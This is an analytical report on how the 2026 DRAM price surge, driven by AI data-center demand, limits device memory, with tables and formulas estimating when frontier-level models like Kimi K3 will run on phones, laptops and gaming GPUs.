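Apple, AMD and NVIDIA have not published how many of these machines they have sold. Steam's figures suggest that the machines are rare among gamers. Only about one machine in 200 has more than 64 GB of memory of any kind, and many of those are probably ordinary desktops with extra RAM.

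### A decade of growth compared

| Class | Typical device | Growth per year | Best device | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 2.4 GB (2016) to 8.5 GB (2026) | 13.5% | 6 GB (2016) to 24 GB (2023) | 22% |
| Laptops and other PCs | 8 GB (2016) to 16 GB (2026) | 7% | 16 GB (2016) to 128 GB (2023), MacBook Pro | 35% |
| Gaming GPUs | 6 GB (2017) to 12 GB (2026) | 8% | 12 GB (2015) to 32 GB (2025) | 10% |
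| Mac Studio | | | 128 GB (2022) to 256 GB (2026) | 19% |

The typical figure for phones is an average. For laptops and gaming GPUs, it is either the most common amount of memory or the amount in the most common device. Memory in the best phones and laptops grew fast until 2023, and including the three years since then would lower the growth rate to 15 percent for phones and 23 percent for laptops.

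If memory keeps growing 13.5 percent a year in phones and 10 percent a year in top gaming cards, both will take about 40 years to reach Kimi K3's current size.

Growth in device memory also does little to shorten the capability lag. If the memory needed for a given ability shrinks tenfold a year, 10 percent annual growth in gaming GPU memory cuts K3's lag by less than a month, from 1.69 to 1.62 years. Nearly all of the progress on devices has to come from better small models.

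### What fits where

The table below assumes that a phone can spare half its memory. A PC with 16 GB keeps about 6 GB for the operating system and a browser, and a graphics card keeps 1 or 2 GB for the screen image. Of what is left, 15 percent goes to the KV cache and working space. At 4.25 bits per weight, the number of parameters that fit, in billions, is then

$$\text{free memory in GB} \times 0.85 \times \frac{8}{4.25} = 1.6 \times \text{free memory in GB}$$

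For an RTX 5090 this gives about 48 billion, compared with 60 billion if the weights filled the whole card.

The device counts are rougher. Valve reported 132 million monthly Steam users for 2021, and Steam has grown since, so the computer counts are the survey's shares multiplied by an assumed 150 million machines. The phone count is based on the assumptions that makers sold about 1.2 billion phones a year over the past four years, that about half of them have at least 8 GB, and that some are no longer in use. The last two rows are guesses.

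| Device | Free for a model | Largest 4-bit model | Number in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with 8 GB | 4 GB | 6 billion parameters | about 2 billion, including better phones |
| Phone with 12 GB | 6 GB | 10 billion | a few hundred million |
| PC with 16 GB of RAM | 10 GB | 16 billion | at least 60 million |
| PC with 32 GB of RAM | 25 GB | 40 billion | at least 55 million |
| Graphics card with 8 GB | 7 GB | 11 billion | 50 million |
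| Graphics card with 12 GB | 11 GB | 18 billion | 20 to 30 million |
| Graphics card with 16 GB | 15 GB | 24 billion | 15 to 25 million |
| Graphics card with 24 GB | 23 GB | 37 billion | about 3 million |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 30 GB | 48 billion | under 3 million |
| Desktop with 128 GB of unified memory | 110 GB | 176 billion | perhaps a few hundred thousand |
| Mac Studio with 512 GB | 480 GB | 770 billion | perhaps tens of thousands |

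The rows for PCs count only machines on Steam. The world has well over a billion PCs, so the true number with 16 GB is probably several times higher. These PCs can hold larger models than many gaming cards can, but ordinary RAM is so slow that the largest models they can hold are practical only if they use a mixture-of-experts design. Many machines appear twice, once for their RAM and once for their graphics card.

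The model sizes in the table are somewhat optimistic, because popular "4-bit" files often use more than 4.25 bits per weight. The conventional 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B uses 5.2 bits per weight, and at that precision every model would have to be about a fifth smaller.

Compression affects how many people can run a model far more than new hardware does. At 4.25 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes 14.3 GB before any cache, which is slightly too much for a 16 GB card under these assumptions. It needs a card with 24 GB or more, which only a few million gamers have. PrismML's ternary version is somewhat less capable, but it takes 7.2 GB and fits on a 12 GB card. Between 27 and 40 percent of the machines on Steam, or 40 to 60 million, have at least 12 GB of VRAM. The 1-bit version fits on a phone with 12 GB of memory, though with little room for context.

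## DRAM prices and the supply of memory for devices

The 32 GB of memory in a good laptop cost about $64 when DRAM sold for 25 cents per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte). At the average price of autumn 2026, the same amount costs almost $490. Device makers and AI data centers buy memory from the same few companies, and the data centers can pay more. New factories will add little supply before 2028.

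### What memory costs now

Worldwide DRAM revenue came close to $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369 percent more than a year earlier, according to the market research firm Counterpoint, as reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. Bits shipped rose by only about 4 percent from the previous quarter (钛媒体, *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%*, 2026).

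The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit. Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, gives 20 to 30 cents as the earlier level, but prices had probably passed that by the autumn of 2025. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) forecast that DRAM supply would grow 16 percent in 2026. If shipments grew that much over the year, the average price in the third quarter of 2025 was

$$\frac{1.90 \times 1.16}{4.69} \approx 0.47$$

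dollars per gigabit, and it quadrupled within a year.

Prices for standard PC and server memory chips rose even more. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, which large buyers negotiate with manufacturers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or from 54 cents to $3 per gigabit.

| Amount of memory | At $0.25 per gigabit | At $1.90 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 GB (average new phone) | $17 | $129 | $204 |
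| 16 GB | $32 | $243 | $384 |
| 32 GB | $64 | $486 | $768 |
| 128 GB | $256 | $1,946 | $3,072 |
| 1.4 TB (roughly Kimi K3's experts) | $2,800 | $21,300 | $33,600 |
| 1.56 TB (all of Kimi K3) | $3,120 | $23,700 | $37,400 |

Enough memory for K3 used to cost about as much as a good gaming PC and now costs as much as a new car. The table's prices cover only the chips. A machine that can hold that many costs extra, and with ordinary DRAM it would still run K3 slowly.

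A 32 GB DDR5 kit averaged about $675 in American shops in November (Pritchard, 2026, *RAM Prices in 2027*). This is less than the kit's 16 chips would cost at September's contract price, perhaps because sellers are still using up chips they bought earlier. If so, shop prices will keep rising for a while even if contract prices stop rising.

### How AI servers take memory from phones and PCs

Factories make DRAM on thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cut each wafer into hundreds of chips. HBM, server modules and phone memory use different chips, but Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which together earn 87 percent of DRAM revenue, make all three from the same limited supply of wafers and factory space. IDC calls this a zero-sum game, since a wafer used for an AI chip's HBM can't be used for a mid-range phone's memory.

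HBM needs more wafer area per bit than other DRAM (TrendForce, *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight*, 2026). Micron has put the ratio at about three to one for HBM3E, the previous generation. HBM chips need space for thousands of vertical connections, and one faulty chip can spoil a whole stack. At that ratio, if a company making phone memory on 100 wafers switches 30 of them to HBM, those 30 yield only as many bits as 10 did before, so its total output of bits falls by 20 percent.

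In 2026, though, ordinary memory was in even greater demand than HBM. HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, but revenue from DDR, the kind in PCs and most servers, grew 500 percent, and revenue from LPDDR, the kind in phones, grew almost 400 percent, according to 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint attributes much of this growth to AI agents, which run programs and search files on ordinary processors (CPUs) with ordinary memory. AI data centers used to have four GPUs for every CPU, but they now have two and are moving toward one.

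NVIDIA's Rubin rack has 1.5 TB of DRAM per CPU, about three times as much as the previous generation. Its 36 CPUs have 54 TB in total, in addition to the HBM on the GPUs. This DRAM is LPDDR, the type used in phones, and one rack has as much of it as 6,350 average phones. NVIDIA ships more than 1,000 of these racks a month, and their LPDDR would be enough for over six million phones.

Server memory has also become more profitable than HBM, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. If an HBM customer refuses a higher price, the manufacturer can make server modules instead. That puts upward pressure on HBM prices, but it doesn't increase the supply of memory for phones and PCs, because both products go to data centers.

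TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that HBM and server modules will take 51 percent of all DRAM bits in 2026 and that their combined supply will grow 27 percent in 2027. For every 100 bits made in 2026, that leaves 49 for everything else. If total output grows 16 percent in 2027, to 116 bits, HBM and server modules will take 65 and leave 51, about 5 percent more than in 2026. If total output grows less than about 14 percent, phones, PCs and graphics cards will get less memory than in 2026. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce has warned that the supply of PC memory in particular could shrink.

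### A small shortfall and a large price increase

TrendForce estimates the 2026 DRAM shortfall at only 1 to 2 percent of demand. Such a small gap could multiply prices because neither buyers nor manufacturers can adjust quickly. Cloud companies will pay very high prices for memory rather than leave much more expensive AI chips idle, and manufacturers can't build factories in a year. In November 2025, TrendForce (2025) found that extra investment would barely increase output in 2026. Samsung and SK hynix had a little cleanroom space left, and Micron was waiting for a new American factory that would not open before 2027. Prices therefore had to rise until some buyers, mostly device makers and their customers, stopped buying.

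Higher DRAM prices affect cheap phones most. The 4 GB of memory in an entry-level phone costs $8 at 25 cents per gigabit and $61 at $1.90. The higher cost is about 40 percent of the price of a $150 phone. People bought more than 360 million phones below that price in 2025, according to IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026), and IDC doubts that manufacturers can keep selling them. Shipments of phones and PCs were down by about 20 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung made a record operating profit that quarter, although its mobile division lost money.

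Long contracts add to the pressure on small buyers. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports that AI and cloud companies are signing three- to five-year supply agreements that cover up to 70 percent of the big manufacturers' capacity. Many of the newer agreements limit how far prices can rise, and such limits apply to about half of all purchases, according to 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. When supply tightens further, the price increases fall on the other half of purchases.

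Buyers without contracts may also have trouble getting memory at all. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. This probably refers to the supply left after the manufacturers have served their contract customers rather than to total output, because TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter.

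### Why data centers can outbid device owners

Data center owners can pay more for each gigabyte of memory because many people can share it. Hwang expects the newest HBM to approach $4 per gigabit. At that price, the memory for one copy of K3's weights costs about $50,000. If 250 people use that copy at once, that is $200 per person, not counting their KV caches. A laptop with 32 GB has $490 worth of memory, but it can run only a much weaker model, and its memory is idle for most of the day.

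Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that it was "quite terrible" how much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers. Two days after the episode, he met about 50 Samsung executives in South Korea, though neither company has reported a supply deal. After a backlash, Altman said the remarks had been taken out of context and wrote on X, "I want you to have so much RAM." Data centers use memory more efficiently, but most people bought the memory in their PCs for work and games, and those uses don't move to a data center because AI companies need the chips.

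### Data centers are short of memory too

Cloud companies can outbid phone makers for memory, but the shortage also limits what they can build. TrendForce estimated in August that memory would take 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, and that their total spending would grow by half. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 would go to things other than memory, compared with $48 of the $150 they would spend in 2027. Spending on processors, buildings and power would fall by about a tenth, even as total spending reached a record.

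That looks hard to sustain. Some cloud companies already have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their business brings in. TrendForce expects that they may install less memory per server, ask for AI chips with less HBM, or consider chips with a model's design wired into the silicon. NVIDIA's tests of Rubin Ultra versions with a quarter or less of the announced HBM are consistent with this expectation.

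Expensive memory therefore slows growth in both the memory needs of frontier models and the memory of devices. It gives frontier developers a reason to keep their models smaller and phone makers a reason to stay at 8 GB instead of moving to 12. The effect is probably stronger on phones, because makers of cheap phones lack large margins to absorb the cost.

### The long fall in prices and the earlier booms

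The research group AI Impacts calculated in 2020 that the price of a gigabyte of memory had fallen about tenfold every five years since 1957, or 37 percent a year. After 2010 the decline slowed to about tenfold every 14 years, or 15 percent a year, as manufacturers found it harder to shrink the capacitors that store each bit.

The price of DRAM rose from 25 cents to $1.90 per gigabit, a factor of 7.6. That reverses about 12 years of price declines at the slower rate. A gigabyte of DRAM now costs roughly what it did around 2010.

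Although DRAM prices have risen, the cost of making each bit is still falling, according to TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026), which projects $1.6 trillion of operating profit on $2 trillion of DRAM revenue from 2026 to 2028. At that 80% margin, a gigabit that sells for $1.90 would cost less than 40 cents to make, so prices could fall a long way if competition returns.

In earlier cycles, high prices led every manufacturer to build factories, the new capacity arrived at about the same time two or three years later, and prices collapsed. The last big boom peaked in 2018 at about $1 per gigabit for server modules. The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip then fell by two thirds, from about $8.20 in September 2018 to $2.80 at the end of 2019. In October 2026 the same kind of chip cost $27.50.

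The current boom is larger than any of these. In past cycles, contract prices rose by at most about 35 percent in a quarter, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. They rose 53 to 58 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

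Some analysts think this boom will also end differently. IDC says the move of wafers from devices to data centers may be permanent. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* argues that long supply agreements may dampen price swings and that profit margins will settle above their old average. A manufacturer with orders for years ahead is less likely to build too much or dump unsold chips.

But contracts help the manufacturers only as long as customers want the memory and can pay for it. A few cloud companies now account for much of the demand, and they are all counting on AI to be profitable. If they cut back together, the manufacturers would have new factories and too few buyers, much as in 2019. Phone and PC makers, with their hundreds of millions of customers, were a steadier source of demand.

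### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Memory makers expect the longest shortage. Samsung has warned that it could last until 2028 (Amir, 2026, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*), and TechRadar has reported a warning of shortages until 2030. Memory makers profit from such expectations because customers who fear a long shortage sign long contracts.

TrendForce expects relief earlier than RAM makers do (Morales, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, 2026). On November 18 it forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026, 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and at most 5 percent in each of the third and fourth (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). A week later it expected flat prices in the second half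 of 2027, and two days after that it predicted that prices for all kinds of DRAM would start falling in the first quarter of 2028 (すまほん!!, *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？*, 2026).

Other forecasts fall between these views. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around mid-2027 but remain high. Peter Shu, chairman of the memory-module maker Transcend, thinks prices have little room to rise further and are unlikely to fall. Gartner (2026) expects supply to stay tight in 2027 despite new capacity. IDC's February forecast, which covers device sales up to 2028, shows no return to 2025 prices in that period.

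Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated this boom. In December 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario was a 5.2 percent fall in phone sales in 2026. Two months later, its main forecast was a 12.9 percent fall. TechInsights' forecast of $2 trillion in DRAM revenue covered three years, but TrendForce's latest figures imply $1.8 trillion in the first two. On November 6, TrendForce wrote that price increases would gain momentum in early 2027, but less than two weeks later it forecast a slowdown. Any forecast for 2030 is therefore unreliable, but it is possible to calculate what different outcomes would cost.

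If the average price follows TrendForce's path for conventional DRAM, it reaches about $2.40 per gigabit in mid-2027 and stays there until the end of the year. The table continues from that point.

| After 2027 | Price per gigabit at the end of 2030 | Cost of 32 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Prices stay level | $2.40 | $614 |
| Prices fall 15 percent a year, as after 2010 | $1.47 | $377 |
| Prices fall by two thirds in 15 months, as after 2018, then 15 percent a year | $0.60 | $154 |

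Even after a crash like the last one, 32 GB would cost more than twice the $64 it cost at 25 cents per gigabit. The most likely outcome seems to lie between the last two rows. The gap between prices and production costs is too large to last once new factories open, but contracts and continued demand from data centers should preserve some of it.

### What would bring relief

New factories are the most predictable source of relief. Several manufacturers plan to add capacity in 2027, but TrendForce expects construction and equipment installation to delay large-scale production until the second half of the year. Making a chip also takes months, so most of the extra output will arrive in 2028.

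China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, could help device makers sooner. Its revenue doubled to $14.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, giving it 9.5 percent of the market, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Counterpoint's figures show its share then slipping from 10 to 9 percent in the third quarter. IDC expects smaller Chinese suppliers to ease the shortage somewhat but not to change its course.

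Prices would fall fastest if cloud companies bought less. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that some began to reduce their orders for server memory in the fourth quarter of 2026, but others quickly took up the supply. Demand could also rise again. In mid-2026, a shortage of server CPUs slowed the building of new servers, so American cloud companies accumulated unused DRAM. TrendForce expects CPU supply to improve through 2027, letting these companies build more servers and use up their stocks.

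Flash storage should become cheaper before DRAM does. TrendForce expects flash supply to exceed demand in 2027 and prices to fall. Keeping a large model's experts on a drive would then cost less, but a model run this way would still be too slow for most agents.

### Smaller models against more expensive memory

For anyone who wants a certain level of ability on a device, shrinking models can offset the higher price of memory. If the memory needed for that ability shrinks tenfold a year, the 7.6-fold price increase is canceled after

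$$\frac{\log 7.6}{\log 10} \approx 0.88\ \text{years}$$

or less than 11 months. If capability density doubles only every seven months, it takes about 20 months. Rare facts are an exception, because the memory they need has hardly shrunk.

The shortage also does little to lengthen the capability lag on a given class of device, because growth in device memory was barely shortening it. Expensive memory has a larger effect on ownership, since fewer people will have a device with 32 GB or more to run new models on than would have without the shortage.

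## How long frontier ability takes to reach a consumer device

Models that fit on a top gaming card have usually matched frontier models' scores on general tests 3 to 15 months later. Models that fit on a phone have taken about a year and a half to two years. The lags are probably longer on tests that developers can't prepare for. If small models keep improving at their recent pace, one as capable as Kimi K3 should run on a gaming card between mid-2027 and early 2028.

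### Lags on a gaming card

Epoch AI used data up to August 2025 to compare the best closed models with the best open models that fit on a single gaming card. It allowed up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. For each test, Epoch fitted one line through the record scores of closed models over time and another through those of small open models. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

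| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | 12.4 months |

The Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines several tests, which at the time included MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The three shorter lags are therefore not fully independent. LMArena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. Small models were catching up on LMArena, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

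Epoch assumed a context of only 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and the KV cache for that many would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. (This applies to the older attention design in Epoch's calculation. Newer models need much less cache.)

A year later, the lag on the Intelligence Index looks shorter, at about four to five months. Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B in mid-August 2026. At 4.25 bits per weight it takes 14.3 GB, so it fits on the card easily. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that its score of 52 matches that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.4 had reached at least 51 in March, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and in June Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.5, released in April, a score of 55. Artificial Analysis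 (2026) revised the index in August, but most scores moved by less than a point.

Qwen3.8 27B needed a lot of reasoning to score 52 in Artificial Analysis' testing. A commenter in anana_'s forum thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* put its token use at 2.3 times that of GPT-5.6 Luna. On the firm's newer Progress Index, the model scores 303 at its highest reasoning setting and 262 with reasoning off, according to *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. The lower score is about the same as that of Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, from April, with reasoning on.

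### A broader index gives longer lags

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, some of them private, into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table uses Epoch AI's data from September 2026 and pairs each small model with the first closed model that scored at least as high.

| Small model | Release | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag |
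|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months |
| Magistral Small | June 2025 | 134.2 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 9 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | February 2026 | 144.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 11 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 | 15 months |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |

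The lag seems to have grown, but these scores are imprecise. Epoch's 90 percent range for Qwen3.6 35B-A3B runs from 142.1 to 148.1, so its lag could be anywhere from 8 to 16 months. If gpt-oss-20b had scored 0.2 points lower, its lag would be 11 months instead of 8. Epoch also tests few small models, so a model missing from the table may have reached some of these levels earlier.

Qwen3.8 27B is the most important model without an ECI score. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which have nearly the same Intelligence Index score as Qwen3.8 27B, score 152.0 and 156.2 on the ECI. If Qwen3.8 27B belongs in that range, it lagged the frontier by six to nine months, and the lag has not grown since 2025.

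The measured lag for the same model can vary by more than half a year depending on the tests used. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) found that Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting eight months after GPT-5's release. On the ECI, the lag for Gemma is 15 months. Small models' performance is also uneven across tasks. Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium setting overall and beat it 55 to 46 on agent tasks. But on a test that rewards factual knowledge and penalizes wrong answers, it scored −42, compared with −10 for GPT-5.

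### Laptops and phones

A laptop with 32 GB of ordinary RAM runs a sparse model such as Qwen3.6 35B-A3B fast enough, so the 12-month lag applies to these laptops too. Qwen3.8 27B is dense and much slower, and would take at least 48 minutes to produce an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Laptops with faster unified memory generate answers faster.

The best evidence for a laptop with 16 GB of memory comes from the Progress Index. By November 2026, K2 Horizon 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 263. This was two points more than Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a model five times its size that had matched the frontier of April 2025. The smaller model therefore reached roughly that level at most 19 months after the frontier did. At 4.25 bits per weight, it takes 3.7 GB, which fits comfortably on the laptop and barely on a phone with 8 GB.

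Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) covers 41 models at 4 bits or less, 33 of which ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. Nanbeige4.2-3B used 4.0 GB of memory and solved 67 percent of GPQA Diamond. In Epoch's data, the first closed model to pass that mark was OpenAI's o1, in December 2024. The tests date from August 2026, so phones lagged the frontier by at most 20 months. Qwen3.5 9B solved 79 percent, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done 18 months earlier. But the Qwen model used 6.9 GB, which leaves little for other apps even on a phone with 12 GB.

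Achieving these scores on a phone can require a long wait. Nanbeige4.2-3B generates 14 tokens per second on the iPhone, or about 850 in a minute. When Artificial Analysis limited each answer to one minute of generation, the model's average over five tests fell from 63 to 18.

The investor Tunguz reports a similar lag, with Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matching GPT-4o on several tests 23 months later. Tunguz calls this a 450-fold compression, from 1.8 trillion parameters to 4 billion, but 1.8 trillion is the leaked size of GPT-4, not GPT-4o. Erdil put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters, which would make the compression about 50-fold.

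The smallest models of 2026 remain well behind models that run on gaming cards. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, K2 Horizon 3.7B scores highest, with 242 points on the Progress Index. Gemma 4 31B, which was then more than half a year old, scores 254.

### Open models of any size, and tuning to tests

The lag is shorter when models don't have to fit in a consumer device's memory. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the first five months of 2026, it put the gap at four months, or 8 points. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it scored 157.3 in July, four months after GPT-5.4 Pro became the first closed model to reach that level. Models that fit on a gaming card have therefore often taken several months longer to catch up.

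On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that the record-setting open models of 2026 named in the analysis had lags of 2.2 to 3.4 months, down from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The early figures are less reliable because today's index uses hard tests on which older models all score near the bottom.

A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks measured how long after a closed model an open model first reached each score. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. In 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The lag had been shortest around the release of R1 and had since grown on both kinds of test.

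The likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more to public tests. Developers of closed models probably do this too, but they have more business customers and focus less on benchmark scores.

Other causes may account for part of the difference. People who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the models' scores. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private questions, as OpenAI did with part of FrontierMath. Both problems would make the lag measured on private tests look too long.

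Three of Epoch's four lags for gaming cards come from public tests. For open models in general, the lag is nearly twice as long on private tests. If the same three lags doubled on private tests, they would be 13 to 15 months instead of 6 to 7. LMArena's 12.4 months and the ECI's 12 months for Qwen3.6 35B-A3B are close to that range. About a year is therefore a better guess for a gaming card than six months, and the lag on long real projects may be longer.

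How far a phone-size model trails the frontier can depend on the benchmark. In Epoch's data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, 11 months after the first closed model reached that score. On MMLU-Pro it scored only 52 percent, which Claude 3 Opus had passed by a wide margin 17 months earlier.

### From memory to months

Measured lags cover only levels of ability that small models have already reached. For a model such as Kimi K3, a projection can start from its size instead. Suppose that K3's ability needs $M$ gigabytes today and that a device can spare $D$ gigabytes. Let $H$ be the number of months in which the memory needed for that ability halves, and $r$ the number of times device memory doubles per month. After $t$ months, the ability needs $M \times 2^{-t/H}$ gigabytes and the device offers $D \times 2^{rt}$. The two are equal when

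$$t = \frac{\log_2(M / D)}{1/H + r}$$

This is the lag formula from the first section with device growth written separately.

K3 takes 1,560 GB, and an RTX 5090 can spare about 28 GB after the screen image, a short context and working space. The ability then has to shrink by a factor of 56, or 5.8 halvings. Growth of 10 percent a year in device memory makes $r$ about 0.0115. With $H = 3.3$, the rate in the first version of the densing law,

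$$t = \frac{5.8}{0.303 + 0.0115} \approx 18\ \text{months}$$

With $H = 12$, the result is 61 months, so counting from K3's release in July 2026, an equally capable model would fit on the card in August 2031. In the other case, it would fit in January 2028.

The table repeats the calculation for other devices, assuming for simplicity that their memory also grows 10 percent a year. The average phone has an eighth of the card's usable memory, so it needs three more halvings.

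| Device | Room for weights | Halvings needed | $H = 3.3$ | $H = 5$ | $H = 7$ | $H = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with 128 GB | 94 GB | 4.1 | 13 months | 19 | 26 | 43 |
| RTX 5090 | 28 GB | 5.8 | 18 months | 27 | 38 | 61 |
| Laptop with 16 GB | 8.5 GB | 7.5 | 24 months | 36 | 49 | 79 |
| Average phone | 3.5 GB | 8.8 | 28 months | 42 | 57 | 93 |

The halving time, $H$, affects the wait far more than anything else in the formula. Growth in device memory shortens the wait for the RTX 5090 by less than a month when $H = 3.3$. When $H = 12$, it shortens the wait from 70 months to 61, because device growth then closes a larger share of the gap. For the average phone, it shortens the wait by one month when $H = 3.3$ and by 13 months when $H = 12$.

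The size of the frontier model also matters less. A model with the rumored 10 trillion parameters needs 3.4 times as much memory as K3, but with $H = 3.3$ the wait would rise only from 18 months to 24.

The phone results are the least reliable. They assume that the memory needed for frontier ability will keep shrinking until 3.5 GB is enough, but the smallest models already gain less from distillation than larger ones do. Knowledge of rare facts will take much longer to reach any of these devices, because the memory needed to store it has hardly shrunk.

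### How the formula does on past cases

The ECI provides six cases in which a small model matched a much larger one whose size is public or leaked. The table compares the number of months this took with $H$ times the number of halvings from the larger size to the smaller. The calculation doesn't include device growth because the smaller model's size is already known.

| Large model | Small model that matched it | Actual | $H = 3.3$ | $H = 12$ |
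|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 1.8 trillion parameters | Phi-4, 15 billion | 21 months | 23 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Phi-4, 15 billion | 5 months | 16 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3, 671 billion | Magistral Small, 24 billion | 5 months | 16 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 13 months | 14 | 51 |
| Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 7 months | 16 | 59 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 9 months | 9 | 33 |

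A halving time of 3.3 months gives a date within two months of the actual one in three cases and a date that is much too late in the other three. A halving time of 12 months gives dates that are far too late in all six. It would have put GPT-4's general ability on a gaming card in 2030, but Phi-4 matched that ability on one in 2024.

In two of the cases where a small model matched a large one sooner than the formula predicted, involving DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the small model had been trained to reason at length and the large one had not. This one-time gain won't help small models match K3 sooner, because K3 already reasons. Llama 3.1 was probably larger than its ability required. The formula assumes that the first model to reach a given level is the smallest that could have done so at the time, but developers often find a smaller one quickly. For example, Thinking Machines released Inkling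 and Inkling-Small on the same day in July 2026, and Inkling-Small scored slightly higher on the ECI.

The phone case in Tunguz's post gives a similar result. With $H = 3.3$, shrinking GPT-4o from 200 billion parameters to 4 billion should take 19 months, and it took 23.

All these cases measure ability by test scores, so any tuning to the tests makes the true halving time longer than the measured one. If ability on unfamiliar work takes twice as long to reach small models, $H$ would be nearly 7, and the K3 projection for a gaming card would move from January 2028 to September 2029.

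The trend in ECI scores suggests an earlier date. Between Phi-4 and Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, the best score among models that run on a gaming card rose by 10.5 points a year. At that pace, it would reach K3's 157.3 points in June 2027, 11 months after K3's release. A reasonable estimate is therefore that models on a gaming card will match K3's test scores in the second half of 2027, and its performance on work they weren't tuned for in 2028 or 2029.

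### Osman's forecast

In mid-2026, Ahmad Osman, who runs a local AI company, forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) that a single RTX 5090 would run a model in the class of GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, or by late 2027, and called this conservative. The forecast is about a new model of equal ability, since GLM-5.2 itself has about 750 billion parameters and would take 400 GB at 4.25 bits per parameter.

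Going from 400 GB to 28 GB takes 3.8 halvings. With the densing law's halving time of 3.3 months, the formula gives 12 months. Osman's forecast of 18 months implies a halving time of about five months, so it was more cautious than the law Osman cited to support it.

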